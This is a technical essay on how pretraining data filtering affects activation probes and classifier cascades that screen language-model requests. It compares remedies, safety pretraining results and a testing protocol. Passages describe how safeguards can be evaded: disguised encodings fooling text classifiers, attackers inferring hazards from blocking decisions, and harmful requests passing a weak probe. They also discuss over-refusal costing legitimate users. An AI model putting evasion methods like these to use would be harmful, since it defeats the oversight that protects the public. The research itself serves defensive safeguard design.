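Anthropic had taken a more active approach with Claude Opus 4.7. In its release announcement, it says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but doesn't describe the method. The effect is hard to judge from outside. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. The blog jcmunera reports scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, and calls the gap intentional. But Mythos Preview is more capable overall, so some of the gap would probably exist even without those efforts.

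Neither case is a documented example of pretraining filtering. Leaving out practice tasks is different from removing text about security, and Opus 5 may have read a lot of that text. The system card mentions only general "data cleaning and filtering methods", and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about the release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's accounts don't test probe quality either. The Opus 5 card confirms NeuralTrust's report that the safeguards start with an activation probe, but it gives recall only for the safeguards as a whole.

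Opus 5 therefore probably belongs in the first row of the table, where the model has both the ability and the feature. Its relevance to filtering is indirect. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as debugging, and a filter that removed security manuals would leave most of the code that teaches those skills. A filtered model that programmed well enough might find vulnerabilities even if it had read little about how attackers use them.

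### Harms that need little specialist knowledge

Harassment requires little knowledge that a filter could remove. Any fluent model can write a threatening message, and the user supplies the victim's name and circumstances. Li and colleagues' model trained without 4chan data was only somewhat less toxic than the one trained with it.

The filtered model can therefore still produce toxic text, but it may be worse at recognizing it. On the hardest hate-speech test, Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter roughly halved the estimated recall of their fine-tuned classifiers, though the size of the loss for probes is uncertain. If a probe for toxicity did become weaker, more abuse would succeed, and the small reduction in the model's ability to produce toxic text would do little to offset this.

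Refusal training stops many of these requests, but not all. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without its production probes. The model gave harmless responses 96.3% of the time when developers accessed it directly. It did slightly worse than recent models, mainly because it sometimes gave too much practical detail about illegal substances and disordered eating. Setting harmful dieting targets for a particular person takes little more than arithmetic and everyday knowledge of food, so filtering out specialist text would not prevent a model from doing it.

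### The cost of flagging a whole subject

If a probe on a filtered model can recognise only the subject, the developer can escalate everything about that subject. The compute required depends on how common the subject is, and would be low for biology at 2% of traffic, as in the earlier example. If programming made up 30% of traffic, the same formula would give 0.30 × 64 = 19.2, more than five times the compute used by Anthropic's production cascade.

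The second stage would then have to make every distinction within the subject by itself. In a million exchanges, 20,000 would be about biology, and nearly all of those would be legitimate. If the second stage wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 200 would be refused unnecessarily. At 5%, it would be about 1,000, which is twice as many as Anthropic's production system refuses in total per million exchanges across all its traffic.

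Anthropic's cyber safeguards suggest how useful finer distinctions can be. In Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, Dianne Penn of Anthropic describes a college student who asks Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. Fable 5 would refuse, whereas Opus 5 allows that request but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and the system card reports nearly the same coverage of the uses that Anthropic still counts as harmful. The difference comes from a change of policy, and there is no sign that Fable 5's probe was unable to tell the two kinds of request apart. If a probe couldn't tell them apart, the second stage would have to do so alone.

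False alarms do less harm when the filtered model lacks the knowledge, because a virologist who gets a refusal loses only a poor answer. But if the virologist pastes in a paper, the refusal blocks a summary or checklist that the model could have written well. A probe that covers the whole subject of harassment would also flag victims who want to document threats and moderators deciding whether to remove those threats. The filtered model can still help these people, so each wrongful refusal deprives them of a useful answer.

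## What can monitor a filtered model if its own activations are not enough?

A monitor needs some knowledge of a hazard to detect it. If filtering has removed that knowledge from the protected model, a developer can supply some of it through labelled examples, or use a separate model that has it and reads the text of each exchange. Before pretraining starts, a developer can also rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. The table compares the remedies for a finished model, with compute given as a share of what the protected model uses.

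| Remedy | Source of the knowledge | Extra compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Protected model | About 0.1% | Recognises medical text in filtered models |
| One retrained layer | Protected model and labelled examples | About 4% | Strong on an unfiltered model |
| External classifier | Its own pretraining | 2% to 25% if it reads everything | Strong on weapons requests |
| Small reader | Its own training on the subject | About 0.5% | Recognises medical text, untested on harmful requests |
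| Probe and classifier combined | Both models | Depends on the share escalated | Best against recorded attacks, on an unfiltered model |

### Refitting the probe with more examples

Refitting the probe takes little enough work to try first. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* offers evidence that a probe can work with very few harmful examples. But the researchers wanted to measure probes separately from the model's accuracy, so they selected their data based on what the model already knew. In a spam task, they asked the model directly whether each email was spam. In a test of dishonest answers, they trained only on questions the model had first answered correctly. Their result therefore applies to distinctions the model can already make, and a filtered model may have lost the one the probe needs.

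A developer can check whether more labelled examples would help by refitting the probe with 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of them. The test requests should name substances and methods that are absent from the probe's training set, so that memorised names don't raise recall. If recall levels off well below that of a probe on the unfiltered model, more labelling probably won't help.

### Retraining the last layer in a separate branch

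A linear probe can only weight the features already in a model's activations, whereas a retrained layer can combine them into new ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Claude 3 model as a classifier and kept the original layer for writing answers. The computation splits before the last layer, so the classifier can't affect the answers, and the developer can update the classifier without changing the deployed model.

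To score a prompt, the system appends a question to it, as a suffix probe does. The original layers process both, then the retrained layer predicts "harmful" or "not". With only this layer retrained, the system roughly matched a separate classifier that used a quarter of the protected model's compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

Retraining the extra layers might be worthwhile on a filtered model. One layer of a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 200 million weights, about 50,000 times as many as a linear probe, so it can learn far more from labelled examples. But its input still comes from the unchanged earlier layers. If those layers encode little more than the spelling of a precursor's name, the retrained layer would have to learn the relevant chemistry from the labelled examples.

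The Anthropic results also suggest that the method depends heavily on pretraining. The branch performed as well as some separate classifiers on the final test of disguised prompts and real attacks, even though its loss was much higher than theirs on prompts like those in its training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model underneath helped it generalise. With a filtered model, the branch could lose some of that advantage.

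The appended question could restore some knowledge. Anthropic's version is about a hundred words long and already contains advice, such as a warning that "cake recipe" may be a code word for anthrax. A developer could add a page, hidden from users, about danger signs in the missing subject. This might work, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from an abstract in the prompt, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues didn't test it. It would also use a lot of computation. If the short question uses 3% of the model's computation, a page five times as long would use about 15%, and the extra processing can delay the answer.

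### A separate model that has seen the subject

Filtering the protected model's pretraining data does not affect an external classifier. But if a company filters the pretraining data of all its models, this includes the model it turns into a classifier. The company would have to keep an unfiltered model for this purpose, or train a filtered one further on the removed documents.

That classifier contains the knowledge the company wanted to keep out of its public model. Anyone who stole the weights could try to fine-tune it to answer questions instead of scoring them. Even without the weights, an attacker could learn from its decisions. If it blocks one version of a procedure and passes nine similar ones, the attacker has a clue about which version is dangerous. A developer who publishes a filtered model's weights faces a worse problem, because publishing the classifier too could give away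 what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company would already have to guard the capable model, so using it to monitor the filtered one would add less risk than building another capable model.

A small monitoring model is safer to keep, because recognising a subject takes less ability than explaining it. One of Rathi and Radford's pairs of networks, with 122 million parameters in total, reached an F1 score of 0.880 at identifying medical tokens in web pages. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model three times as large, reached 0.812. But in the researchers' tests, unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for their scores on medical exam questions to be informative.

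At two operations per parameter, the pair needs about 0.24 billion operations per token, or 0.5% of what Gemma 3 27B needs. One of its networks processes the text backwards from the end, so it has to start again whenever the text grows. This makes the pair better suited to prompts than to answers in progress. A developer that filtered its pretraining corpus may already have a similar pair, since Rathi and Radford built theirs for that purpose. But theirs detects whether text is about a subject, not whether it is harmful, and it was trained on papers and web pages, which differ from users' requests.

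Text classifiers are also easier to fool with disguised wording. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, recommends using activation monitors together with independent filters on inputs and outputs. It recommends that these filters handle common encodings, such as Base64, and take earlier turns of a conversation into account. It also argues that activation monitors are often harder to bypass because they are tied to the model's understanding of its own response. A filtered model may lack that understanding, so the input and output filters matter more.

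Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model that lacks knowledge of a subject will have to reason at length about tasks in that subject, which gives an outside classifier much more text to examine.

### Getting exchanges past a weak probe

In Anthropic's production system, the external classifier only runs on exchanges that the probe escalates. In the earlier example of a pasted research paper, the probe on the filtered model scored the request −2. The classifier would not run on that request, so it would pass regardless of the weights in the combined score.

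A developer can instead escalate every exchange about the filtered subject, regardless of the probe's score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI has a system like this, in which a fast first classifier checks only whether content is related to biology.

The subject route can also run alongside the probe. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the biology route adds another 2%, the second stage uses 0.075 × 64 = 4.8 units of compute, on the scale where Anthropic's production system uses 3.5. A small reader might add about 2, if it is as small relative to the second stage as the 122-million pair is relative to Gemma 3 4B. The total of about 6.8 is almost twice the compute of the production system but about a quarter of that of the cascade of two language models. For programming, at 30% of traffic, the total would be about 25, almost as much as that cascade.

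The final score would need new weights as well. Suppose the reader escalates a harmful request, the external classifier scores it at 2 and the weak probe scores it at −3. With Anthropic's weights, the result is

0.55 × (−3) + 0.45 × 2 = −0.75

If the system refuses only requests that score above 0, this request passes even though the external classifier was right. For exchanges that arrive by the subject route, the developer could use the external classifier's score alone, or use attacks on the filtered model to choose new weights.

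### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep what harmful documents can teach while changing how they present it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little unsafe content as possible. A language model then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the content is sensitive. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.

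The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into educational articles. To label unsafe text, they inserted a special warning token at 5% of its positions.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, then gave them all the same safety training. Next, they fine-tuned the models on maths problems, a harmless kind of training that can still weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

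| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |

Combining the warning label with a decoding method that discards candidate continuations likely to lead to it reduced the rate to 8.4%. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed between versions of the data.

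Deleting everything unsafe therefore gave worse results than leaving it in, and Maini and colleagues suggest that the model never learned how to respond to unsafe patterns. But their safest subset is much narrower than most filtered corpora, since a page with even mild profanity scores 1. The training data for the last two rows also includes direct lessons in refusing, so the lower rates don't show that the models recognised harm better.

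Maini and colleagues intended the warning label to separate the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe text, but they report no probe results. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compares models that began receiving the rewritten material at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. The model that never received it trained only on safe text. Linear probes fitted to each model's final layer separated safe from unsafe web pages more cleanly when the rewritten material was introduced earlier, especially with warning labels.

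This is the most direct evidence that rewriting can preserve features for a probe. However, the models with earlier starts also saw more of the rewritten text, so the benefit may come from the amount as well as the timing. The test used web pages instead of requests, and it used only the final layer, where earlier work found toxicity harder to read than in the first third of the layers. With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining, rather than at the earliest point.

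The warning label could also serve as a ready-made monitor. A model's raw score for any next token is

score = u·h

where u is the token's output vector and h is the final activation after rescaling. This has the same form as a linear probe, except that pretraining has chosen the weights. The special decoding method already uses the label's probability to compare continuations. A developer could record that probability as a harm score at almost no cost, though Maini and colleagues did not test it for this purpose.

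Rewriting is harder to apply to weapons research. One rewriting prompt told the language model to keep every idea in a text, which would preserve the facts that a filter for biological threats is meant to remove. A developer would instead have to keep the warning that a technique is dangerous and leave out how it works. It is not known whether such warnings would be enough to give a probe a usable feature.

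### A test with matched models

Before relying on a probe, a developer can compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one that differs only in the removed text. The models released with *Deep Ignorance* provide such pairs for biology. The test could run as follows:

1. Use the same architecture, number of training tokens and later safety training for both models. If possible, pretrain each version more than once, to see how much results vary by chance.
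2. Collect harmful requests, legitimate requests in the same field and ordinary conversations. People who know the field, or a model trained on it, should label them once, and both models should use the same labels.
3. Refit a probe at every layer of each model, and choose the best layer on data kept out of the final test.
4. Set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless examples, then measure recall. Do this once against ordinary conversations, for the broad subject, and again against legitimate requests in the field.
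5. Repeat the test with the missing information pasted into the prompt. Harmless requests need similar documents, or the probe could simply learn to flag prompts with attachments.
6. Run the same comparison on a hazard that neither corpus filtered out, to measure any general difference between the models.

Tsatsos recommends setting the thresholds on the developer's own traffic, because a threshold chosen on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. With 10,000 harmless examples, a rate of 0.1% means only ten false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 examples the range would be much narrower, but few developers will have that many legitimate virology questions. With 1,000 harmful requests, a measured recall of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

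Suppose recall within the filtered field falls from 80% on the unfiltered model to 50% on the filtered one, while recall on the control hazard falls from 78% to 75%. The loss specific to the filtered field is then 30 − 3 = 27 percentage points. The developer can run the other monitors on the same examples to find the cause.

| Result on the filtered model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old probe fails but a refitted one matches the unfiltered model | The feature has moved to another direction |
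| The refitted probe finds the subject but not the harmful requests within it | Only the finer distinction is weaker |
| The refitted probe fails but a retrained last layer succeeds | The information remains, but a linear probe can't read it |
| Both fail while an external classifier succeeds | Filtering has removed the feature |
| All of them fail | The labels or the examples are at fault |

The case for feature loss is stronger if recall also falls step by step as the filter becomes stricter, and if extra examples don't restore it. If a refitted probe's recall on the harder, within-field test stays within a few points of the unfiltered model's, that would be evidence against feature loss. A small difference in AUROC, or good recall against ordinary conversations alone, would not be enough to rule it out.

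For the prompts with pasted documents, the developer should also record whether the filtered model gives a useful answer, and calculate the probe's recall separately for the requests where it does. If the document restores both the model's ability to help and the probe's recall, the probe can remain the first filter. If it restores only the model's ability to help, the developer needs a way to send requests to the second stage that doesn't depend on the model's activations.
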